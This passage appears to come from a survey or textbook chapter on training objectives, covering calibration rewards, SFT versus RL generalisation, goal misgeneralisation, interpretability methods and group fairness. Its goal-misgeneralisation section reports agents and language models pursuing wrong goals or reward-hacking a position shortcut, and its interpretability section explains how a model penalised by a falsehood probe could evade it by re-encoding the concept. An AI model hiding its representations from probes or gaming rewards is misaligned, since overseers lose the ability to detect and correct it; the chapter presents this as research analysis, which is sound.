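The second part is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so stating that probability maximises the expected reward for any given answer. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.06 on average if the model states 25% confidence and −0.5 if it states 100%.

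Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the first $c$, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues also show that some other confidence penalties would bring this problem back. With the logarithmic penalty used in cross-entropy, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would score $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. The wrong answer would score higher whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

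They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the evidence was often incomplete. In a separate experiment, they trained it on mathematics problems. The table compares the new reward with the usual one for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, so 0 is ideal. The new tasks are question sets that the model didn't train on.

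| Training | Accuracy, familiar task | Calibration error, familiar task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, new reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
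| Mathematics, new reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the familiar tasks, the new reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On new tasks, it roughly halved the calibration error, whereas the correctness reward made calibration worse than before training. Accuracy on new tasks was 2.3 points higher than with the correctness reward after training on HotpotQA, but 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics.

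A model can become better calibrated but less accurate. In a variant of the mathematics experiment, the model first learned from 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. On new tasks, it had the lowest calibration error, 0.18, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%, lower than before any training. Damani and colleagues suspect that the examples made the model forget some of its earlier skills.

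A developer could also keep the correctness reward and train a second model to predict which answers are right. After training on mathematics, one such model matched the new reward's calibration error of 0.10 on familiar problems and better separated right answers from wrong ones. It did worse on new tasks, with a calibration error of 0.33, and this approach requires running two large models. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty helped only a little.

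Even with the new reward, the model's calibration error on new tasks was 0.21, which is large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on unseen variants

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the alternative to training with rewards, trains a model to reproduce example answers word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares how well skills learned by each method carry over when the rules of a task change.

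One task was a card game in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to navigate city streets. In training, the model chose directions such as "north" and "east", and in the test it had to use "left" and "right". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. The table gives accuracy under the new rules, before and after further training of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B.

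| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

(The navigation figures give the share of correct steps, not of completed routes.)

RL improved performance under the new rules in every case, and SFT always reduced it, but most of the difference comes from SFT's losses. In the text version of navigation, the two methods end up 90.5 points apart because SFT lost 79.5 points and RL gained only 11. The results therefore show more clearly that RL preserved an existing skill than that it taught a general one. RL also depended on SFT, since Chu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model first to stabilise the format of its answers.

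The objective alone doesn't explain the difference. When every training game counts a king as 10, a model can get full marks without using the sentence in the prompt that states this rule, whether it is trained on rewards or on example answers. A plausible explanation is that RL strengthens answers the model already gives, so it changes the model's earlier abilities less.

Several replies attribute SFT's failure to its data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces it to prompts that never varied in training. When the researchers varied the instructions, models fine-tuned with SFT handled unseen instructions well and did no worse on the original ones. Varying the instructions resembles pooling data from hospitals with different habits. If a king counts as 10 in half the training games and 13 in the other half, a model has to use the stated rule to get both right. Adding worked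 reasoning to the example answers helped with harder versions of a task, such as larger puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's benchmarks.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also objects that the studies behind the claim used very different conditions, and that Chu and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained no long worked reasoning.

The amount of data also matters. During RL, a model makes many attempts at each problem, so it may learn from far more answers than a typical SFT dataset contains. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of data for Qwen models. SFT generalised much better when it was given as many correct answers as RL had produced, and it generalised as well as RL when it was allowed the same total number of attempts. When the answers also came from a mix of sources instead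 of one larger model, SFT did better than RL.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still accepts that RL has the advantage in models that handle images and text, though it also tries to close the gap by changing the data, by filtering the SFT examples. The replies tested only certain models and benchmarks, so they don't prove that SFT is always as good as RL, but they do show that "SFT memorises" is too strong as a general rule. A developer with a fixed and narrow set of example answers has good reason to worry about new variants of the task, and could try varying the prompts before switching to RL.

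### The right reward and the wrong goal

A model can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct in every training situation. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, happens when the model stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises the standard examples, which come from experiments by Langosco and colleagues in 2022 on simple game-playing agents. In CoinRun, an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

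In another game, agents had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze during training. They later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third game, agents needed keys to open chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agents still collected all the keys, though they could use only half of them.

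These shortcuts are of the same kind as the hospital's mark, but they cause a different kind of failure. A classifier that has learned to rely on the mark does no better than chance at a new hospital, whereas the agent in CoinRun competently pursues the wrong goal. If an agent can cause harm, this could be worse than incompetence.

Researchers can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skills by scoring an agent on both the intended goal and the suspected wrong one. A low score on the intended goal and a high score on the wrong one indicates goal misgeneralisation, while low scores on both suggest that the agent has lost its skills. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this method with a simulated mouse in a maze. Some of its test levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably overvaluing keys.

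The paper's remedy, which is related to group DRO, tries to keep an agent's largest regret on any level small. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. If a few levels have the coin away from the end, an agent that always runs to the end has high regret on them, however rare they are. The method can't help if the coin is at the end of every level that training can produce.

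For current language models, the evidence is less direct. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate for every training question, but the models learned to favour option A, and their behaviour also changed on kinds of data they hadn't trained on. This shows that the pattern can occur in language models. But the researchers deliberately built in a perfect correlation between position and correctness, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the same result. Choosing A is also a much simpler behaviour than running through a level, and describing it as a goal adds little to describing it as a shortcut.

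*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation alongside emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning and that concept ablation fine-tuning made less common. Both are cases of unintended generalisation, but the training data differ. The agent in CoinRun was rewarded only for doing what its designers wanted, while a model fine-tuned on insecure code or harmful advice is copying bad behaviour. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects on current models, but weaker evidence that a correct reward will lead them to pursue the wrong goal.

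## Interpretability

A reward for honest confidence can make a model state how likely its answer is to be right, but not how it reached the answer. To find out whether a pneumonia classifier uses the lungs or the hospital's mark on the X-ray, a developer needs an explanation that is faithful, meaning it describes what the model computes, and meaningful to the people who read it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation can be both while a model relies on features that people can't perceive.

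### The faithful-and-meaningful argument

Ordinary image classifiers rely on imperceptible patterns. A faithful explanation of a classifier has to include these patterns, which mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues therefore conclude that interpretability can't be pursued separately from training. They add that methods which make an explanation look more natural after training hide features that the model uses.

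The experiments with relabelled photographs support the starting point well, at least for images. The requirement that an explanation cover the whole decision is nearly a definition of "faithful", although a doctor might be satisfied with an explanation of most of it.

The last premise is the weakest. People understand many things they can't see, such as ultraviolet markings on flowers, once an instrument detects them and someone describes them. If a brittle feature turned out to be a faint pattern left by one make of camera, the explanation "the model detects the camera" would be both faithful and meaningful. The argument works only for brittle features that have no such description.

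In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many brittle features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on relabelled photographs, which should teach only brittle features, and tested them on pictures rebuilt from robust features. The networks did better than chance, which would be unexpected if the brittle features had nothing to do with visible patterns.

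With random new labels, a network scored 21% to 23% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, where chance is 10%. It scored only 11% to 14% when a fixed rule changed the labels, which is the stricter test. The fixed-rule result was more clearly above chance on a nine-class version of ImageNet, at 22% to 24%, where chance is 11%.

These results are weaker than they look, because Crawford and colleagues found that such rebuilt pictures still contain brittle features, which the networks could have used. A feature that responds to whiskers might also respond to some aspect of them that nobody can describe. Still, "cannot" in the original claim seems too strong, because Ilyas and colleagues give good reason to expect that ordinary networks will be hard to explain but do not prove that nobody can explain them.

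### Gradients that resemble objects

If brittle features make explanations hard to read, adversarial training should make them clearer. Tsipras and colleagues looked for this effect in input gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes with each pixel. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. The only processing was rescaling the gradients and clipping extreme values.

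Tsipras and colleagues also let an attacker change pictures far more than in training. The pictures that fooled a robust network often looked like members of another class, while those that fooled an ordinary network looked like noisy copies of the original. They think this is because people also ignore the small changes that the robust network has learned to ignore. (They cite similar findings by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised the gradients directly.) They call their experiments exploratory, and the evidence is mainly images that readers judge by eye.

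Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes whose features follow bell curves with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$. They measure the angle $\theta$ between $\mu$ and the gradient of the classifier's output $f$:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\langle\mu,\nabla_x f\rangle}{\|\mu\|\,\|\nabla_x f\|}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the classifier's output changes fastest when the input moves straight from one class towards the other. According to the theorem, the lowest cosine over all directions of $\mu$ can be higher for the robust classifier than for the ordinary one.

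In the earlier example of two bell-curve features, with means of 1 and 0.2, ordinary training gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first. The gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second feature, at an angle of about 76° to $\mu$. With the robust weights, the angle falls to about 49°.

The theorem uses straight-line distance, rather than a measure of human perception, both to limit the attacker and to measure the angle. The gradients therefore line up with what people see only if that distance roughly matches what people notice. Also, for photographs, the difference between the average dog and the average cat is a blur with no recognisable features such as a tail or an ear.

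A gradient map can also look sensible without being faithful, because it shows only how the output responds to very small changes. The map for the earlier model, which was flat only at the training points, would leave the hospital's mark blank, even though replacing one mark with the other reverses the output. Adversarial training encourages this kind of flatness around each training picture, so it may be part of the reason a map looks clean. A better test of an explanation is to make the change it describes and see whether the model responds as predicted.

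### Predicting through named concepts

Some models are built to allow that test. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a network into two parts. The first part, $g$, turns an image into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray. The second part, $f$, predicts the final answer from those scores alone. If $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$, joint training minimises

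$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ is the loss on the final answer, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the concepts.

Two alternatives train $g$ on the concepts alone. In sequential training, $f$ then learns from the concept scores that $g$ predicts, whereas in independent training $f$ learns from the true concepts.

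Koh and colleagues used ten concepts to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, and 112 concepts to identify 200 species of bird. In another experiment, they gave each species its own kind of background in training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test.

| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Birds misclassified | Birds misclassified, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
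| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The concept bottleneck did not increase error on knee X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On bird photos, it raised error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. It reduced error when the test photos had different backgrounds from the training photos, because several species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training. But the bottleneck models still misclassified nearly half the birds in that test, and Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

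A user can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes. In the knee task, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Such corrections test how the model uses its concept scores, which a heat map can't do.

The test is less informative if the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a pneumonia model has one concept, "clouded lungs", and its first part raises that score slightly whenever it detects Hospital A's mark. A flexible second part could detect the increase and use the mark to make its prediction, while the explanation would include only the lungs.

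Joint training can reward leakage. In the two-hospital data, using the mark as well as the lungs lowers the task loss from 0.500 to 0.252. Leakage therefore lowers the joint loss whenever it raises the concept loss by less than $0.248/\lambda$. That limit is 0.248 when $\lambda$ is 1, but about 25 when $\lambda$ is 0.01, which hardly restrains the model.

One of Koh and colleagues' results is consistent with leakage, though they didn't measure it directly. When they trained the knee model with $\lambda=0.01$, its scores matched the true concepts less well, and replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Independent training removes the incentive to leak, because the second part of the model never sees the predicted scores in training. On birds, independent training had 4.1 points more error than joint training, and leakage may account for some of the difference.

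Another problem is that every training bird of a species has the same concept labels, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out. A network can therefore score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak, even in a photograph that hides the wings. An explanation that cites the wings would then be meaningful to a reader but false, because the network used the beak.

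### Networks with few connections

Concept bottlenecks require people to choose and label the concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) instead restricted the number of connections in a network and let it form its own concepts. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code with the usual cross-entropy loss. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero by the end.

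A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so each task should need fewer parts. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training text.

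One circuit closes a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If two brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would lose track of nesting in long lists, and the full model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, because nobody had used those inputs to find the circuit.

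Making a model sparser, by setting more of a fixed number of weights to zero, makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and lower loss, because its connections can go in more places and each neuron has fewer of them. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both limits.

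The search for circuits can find a circuit for a rule the original model had no reason to learn. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in the sparse ones, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's.

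In a more realistic task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The names in the search data always had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name worked just as well. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first name. Yet many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on those sentences. The search selected for small circuits that got the answers right, and often found a shortcut instead of the model's own method.

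Drori concludes that the search is flawed, but that sparse training may not be. Gao and colleagues froze unused parts at their average values, while Drori set them to zero. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits, but these may be less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They remove one weight at a time, find the passages where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common. They then restore the weight only where the description applies. The description passes if this recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the description applies to no more than half of the text.

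In a sparse model by Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the nonzero weights had short descriptions that were reliable on new text. In a closer comparison between two models of the same design, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training seems to make weights easier to understand, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such description.

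Removing weights after training may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared dense image models with sparse versions made by removing many of their weights. The sparse models' circuits contained fewer weights only because the models did. They used at least as large a share of the remaining weights as the dense models' circuits used of theirs.

### Interpretability tools in the training objective

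A developer could also use an interpretability tool as part of the training objective. Suppose a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, detects when a language model is about to state something false. Training could penalise the model whenever the probe gives a positive result.

If training penalises a model for falsehoods that a probe detects in its activations, the model can reduce the penalty by representing fewer falsehoods or by representing them in a way the probe doesn't detect. For example, if $a$ is the model's internal activation and the probe measures $a\cdot v$, moving the concept of falsehood to a direction at right angles to $v$ brings the penalty to zero without removing the concept. If stating falsehoods also earns reward elsewhere in training, the model earns more by evading the probe than by representing fewer falsehoods. Leakage in concept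 bottlenecks is a milder version of the same problem, since the concept scores can satisfy the concept loss while carrying other information.

For this reason, some safety researchers call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* summarises their worry that optimisation pressure on a tool eventually degrades it, and supports this with an argument but no experiment. Drori's circuits are related evidence. Selecting them for size and accuracy produced misleading explanations, although the selection changed only the explanations and not the model.

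A similar failure may affect cross-layer transcoders, a tool for tracing how a language model reaches its answers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model whose logic was known, the transcoders could replace a chain of steps with a sum of direct links. If A leads to B and B leads to C, the explanation might show A leading straight to C. That explanation would match the model's behaviour but leave out B, so a developer could not use it to penalise B.

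Still, some methods have already changed behaviour in useful ways. Concept ablation fine-tuning, for example, made emergent misalignment much rarer. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a language model for retracting or correcting its false claims. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system could choose the best of 32 attempts. Only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, and 13 from the corrections resolving the false claims.

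The probes in that experiment read the original model's features, not those of the model being trained. The model being trained therefore couldn't evade the probes by rearranging its own features, though it could still learn to write text that misled them.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes to work out what a model would learn from each piece of data, then intervene so that it learns only what the developers want. The company calls this *intentional design*. The LessWrong post describes it as splitting each training update into meaningful components and choosing which to apply. This differs from penalising a detected thought, but the post leaves open whether the difference is enough to prevent evasion. The method would help only if the components accurately represented what the model would learn, since a component labelled harmless could otherwise teach it something unwanted.

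In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) defends research on training methods that use model internals, but does not claim that developers should adopt them. He is unsure whether using them in frontier models would do more good than harm, and thinks research is needed to find out. He also thinks they are very awkward to fit into current frontier training, so he sees no imminent risk or benefit.

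A commenter on Nanda's post objects less to the research than to helping frontier companies use model internals in training. The commenter wants interpretability tools to remain a held-out test of whether a model is safe, because a tool used in training could stop being a reliable test, just as test data stop measuring generalisation once a developer trains on them. A developer could train with one tool and reserve others for testing, but this works only if the tools have different weaknesses. For example, two probes that read nearly the same direction would miss the same hidden concept.

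## Fairness between groups

An explanation might show that a diagnostic model uses a patient's age, but whether the model is fair to older patients also depends on how often it is right about them and on what people mean by "fair". Machine-learning researchers often use three standards of fairness, and a training objective that improves a model by one standard can make it worse by another.

### Three standards and a conflict

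Let $\hat Y$ be 1 if the model flags a patient as ill and 0 otherwise, $Y$ the true answer and $G$ the patient's group. Equal rates of positive predictions, often called demographic parity, means that the model flags the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B).$$

Equal error rates, or equalised odds, means that the model misses the same share of the ill patients in each group and raises false alarms for the same share of the healthy ones:

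$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The third standard doesn't require equality. It favours the model $h$ with the best worst-group accuracy:

$$\max_h\,\min_g\,P\big(h(X)=Y\mid G=g\big).$$

Group DRO pursues a version of this, with loss in place of accuracy.

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones in both groups, but the illness is more common in group A.

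| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Ill | 50 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 45 | 18 |
| Healthy and flagged | 5 | 8 |
| All flagged | 50 | 26 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 90% | 69% |

The error rates are equal, but the classifier flags 50% of group A and only 26% of group B. If a share $p$ of a group is ill, and the classifier flags a share $t$ of the ill and $f$ of the healthy, it flags $tp+f(1-p)$ of the whole group. When $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the flagged shares differ by

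$$(t-f)(p_A-p_B),$$

which is $0.8\times0.3=0.24$ here. The difference is zero only if the illness is equally common in both groups or if $t=f$, in which case a flag carries no information. A useful classifier therefore can't meet the first two standards when the groups differ in how common the outcome is. To flag 50 patients in group B, it would have to flag at least 30 of the 80 healthy ones.

Equal positive rates make little sense for diagnosis, but they may be reasonable in hiring if prejudice has distorted the recorded outcomes.

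Worst-group accuracy is 90% in this example. A second classifier that was right about 97% of group A and 92% of group B would have unequal error rates, but it would raise worst-group accuracy to 92% and both groups would be better off with it.

### Why removing an attribute looks fair

Suppose the two hospitals in the earlier invented example were two groups of patients, and a network could recognise a patient's group from the scan. A rule based only on the group would then have very unequal error rates, like the rule that read the hospital's mark, while the lung rule's error rates would be equal. Penalising reliance on the group would therefore seem to make the model fair by the second standard. (It wouldn't equalise positive rates, since the lung rule flags 74% of one group and 26% of the other.)

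This reasoning assumes that the lungs are equally informative about everyone, and that a model will use them well once it can't use group membership. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) found that the second assumption can fail even in very simple models.

In one of Khani and Liang's examples, the correct answer is $y=2z_1+2z_2+2z_3$, where the three $z$'s are core features. The model also receives a spurious feature, $s=z_1+2z_2-2z_3$, which adds no information because the core features determine it. The only training example has $z=(1,0,0)$, $s=1$ and $y=2$. Many sets of weights fit it, and they assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

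Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and the other features no weight. With $s$, it can give $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. But $s$ depends on $z_2$ and $z_3$, so the model's predictions now depend on them too.

| | Effective weight on $z_1$ | On $z_2$ | On $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model with $s$ | 2 | 2 | −2 |
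| Model without $s$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For a group who differ mainly in $z_2$, removing $s$ replaces a correct weight with a wrong one. For a group who differ mainly in $z_3$, removing $s$ halves the error in the weight, from 4 to 2. The paper's commentary swaps these two groups, but its weights give the result stated here. We cannot tell from the training example which group will gain.

Removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang keep the same correct answer and training example, but use two spurious features, $s_1=z_1-3z_2$ and $s_2=z_1-3z_3$. A model that has both gives $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ a weight of 2/3 each. If a developer removes $s_2$, the weight on $s_1$ rises to 1, and the effective weight on $z_2$, which should be 2, goes from −2 to −3. Removing $s_2$ therefore worsens predictions for people who differ mainly in $z_2$, even though $s_2$ does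 not depend on $z_2$.

Removing a spurious feature isn't guaranteed to help, even if the data is balanced so that the feature and the label are unrelated. Khani and Liang prove that the effect also depends on how the core features vary in the training and test data.

Similar effects appeared in networks trained on real data. One network learned from 1,000 photographs of celebrities to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick, with a separate input for whether the person wore earrings. A second network had no earrings input. A third also lacked it, but learned to match the first network's answers on 50,000 unlabelled photographs, a form of robust self-training.

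| Group | Share of people | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, plus self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the input lowered average accuracy by one point, and self-training recovered most of that loss. Worst-group accuracy rose by 26 points, so the removal was a clear success by the third standard. But accuracy fell in two groups that together make up two thirds of the people. Khani and Liang also compared a network given both hair colour and earrings as inputs with one given only earrings. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%.

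The results for a filter of abusive comments are more troubling. Removing 17 identity terms reduced the largest difference in accuracy between terms from 70.1 to 28.4 points for abusive comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 for harmless ones. The filter wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments containing "gay", raising accuracy on them by 19 points, but it missed more abusive ones, lowering accuracy by 40. Some of the lost accuracy may have been worth losing, because the people who labelled the data had marked even the statement that a user is gay as toxic.

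### Unequal losses from adversarial training

Penalising brittle features can also widen gaps between groups. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared error rates by class for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of pictures in every class. An attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
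|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

(The paper also gives the cat error under adversarial training as 32.8% and 33.8%.)

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from zero to 66% on cars, but only to 17% on cats. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 4 points for cars and over 23 for cats. Errors on unaltered pictures roughly tripled for both, however, so part of the wider gap may simply come from the network being less accurate overall.

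Xu and colleagues considered this possibility and analysed a problem where lower average accuracy isn't the main cause. Two classes follow bell curves with opposite means, and the harder class is more spread out. For example, suppose that in one dimension the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The best boundary is at about −0.34, where the classifier misclassifies about 4.9% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one.

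An attacker who can move every example by 1 in effect brings the two means to −1 and 1. The best boundary then moves to about 0.24, closer to the hard class. On unaltered examples, the error falls to 1.3% for the easy class and rises to 18.9% for the hard one. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, but the gap between the classes more than doubles. This explains why adversarial training can favour easy classes, but it does not fully match the results on photographs, where all four classes in the table lost ordinary accuracy.

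Their remedy limits how far any class's error may exceed the average. It treats errors on unaltered images separately from the boundary errors that TRADES penalises. When a class exceeds the limit on a validation set, training gives that class more weight, allows larger attacks on its images, or both.

| Training | Average error | Worst class | Average under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
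| Adversarial | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| More weight | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| More weight and larger attacks | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Giving the worst class extra weight, with no other change, cut its error without an attack by 11 points and raised the average error by half a point. On images of house numbers, the average error also fell. But the worst class in CIFAR-10 still had an error rate of about 70% under attack. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviews several later remedies and still calls the results unsatisfactory.

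Xu and colleagues suggest that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others. This is plausible if those groups' faces are harder for the system to tell apart, but the study didn't test it. Its results are for image classes such as cats and cars, not groups of people.

### Fairness at a new hospital

In the largest test on patients, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods, including ERM and group DRO. Each combination had 12 settings and three random seeds.

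They measured how much demographic information a network encoded by freezing its features and training a simple classifier to predict the attribute from them. They defined the fairness gap as the difference in underdiagnosis rates between two groups, where underdiagnosis means labelling ill patients healthy or missing a particular disease. With ERM, the gaps between age groups reached 30 points. Networks that encoded more demographic information also had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising scans with no disease, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

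These correlations don't prove that the networks used the attributes, because a setting that makes a network encode more information of every kind might widen the gaps for another reason.

At the Boston hospital, ERM networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Group DRO closed this gap with a similar AUC, and so did DANN, which trains features that a second network can't use to recognise the patient's group. But when the task was recognising healthy scans, networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. The invented example has the same problem, since its error rates are equal but a flagged patient has a 90% chance of being ill in one group and 69% in the other.

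Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three. So in half the combinations, choosing the fairest network in Boston was a poor or even harmful way to choose a fair one for another hospital.

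*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, a 2023 preprint by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a network trained on Californian scans that had almost no gap between the sexes on scans from there. On the Boston scans, the rate at which it called ill patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

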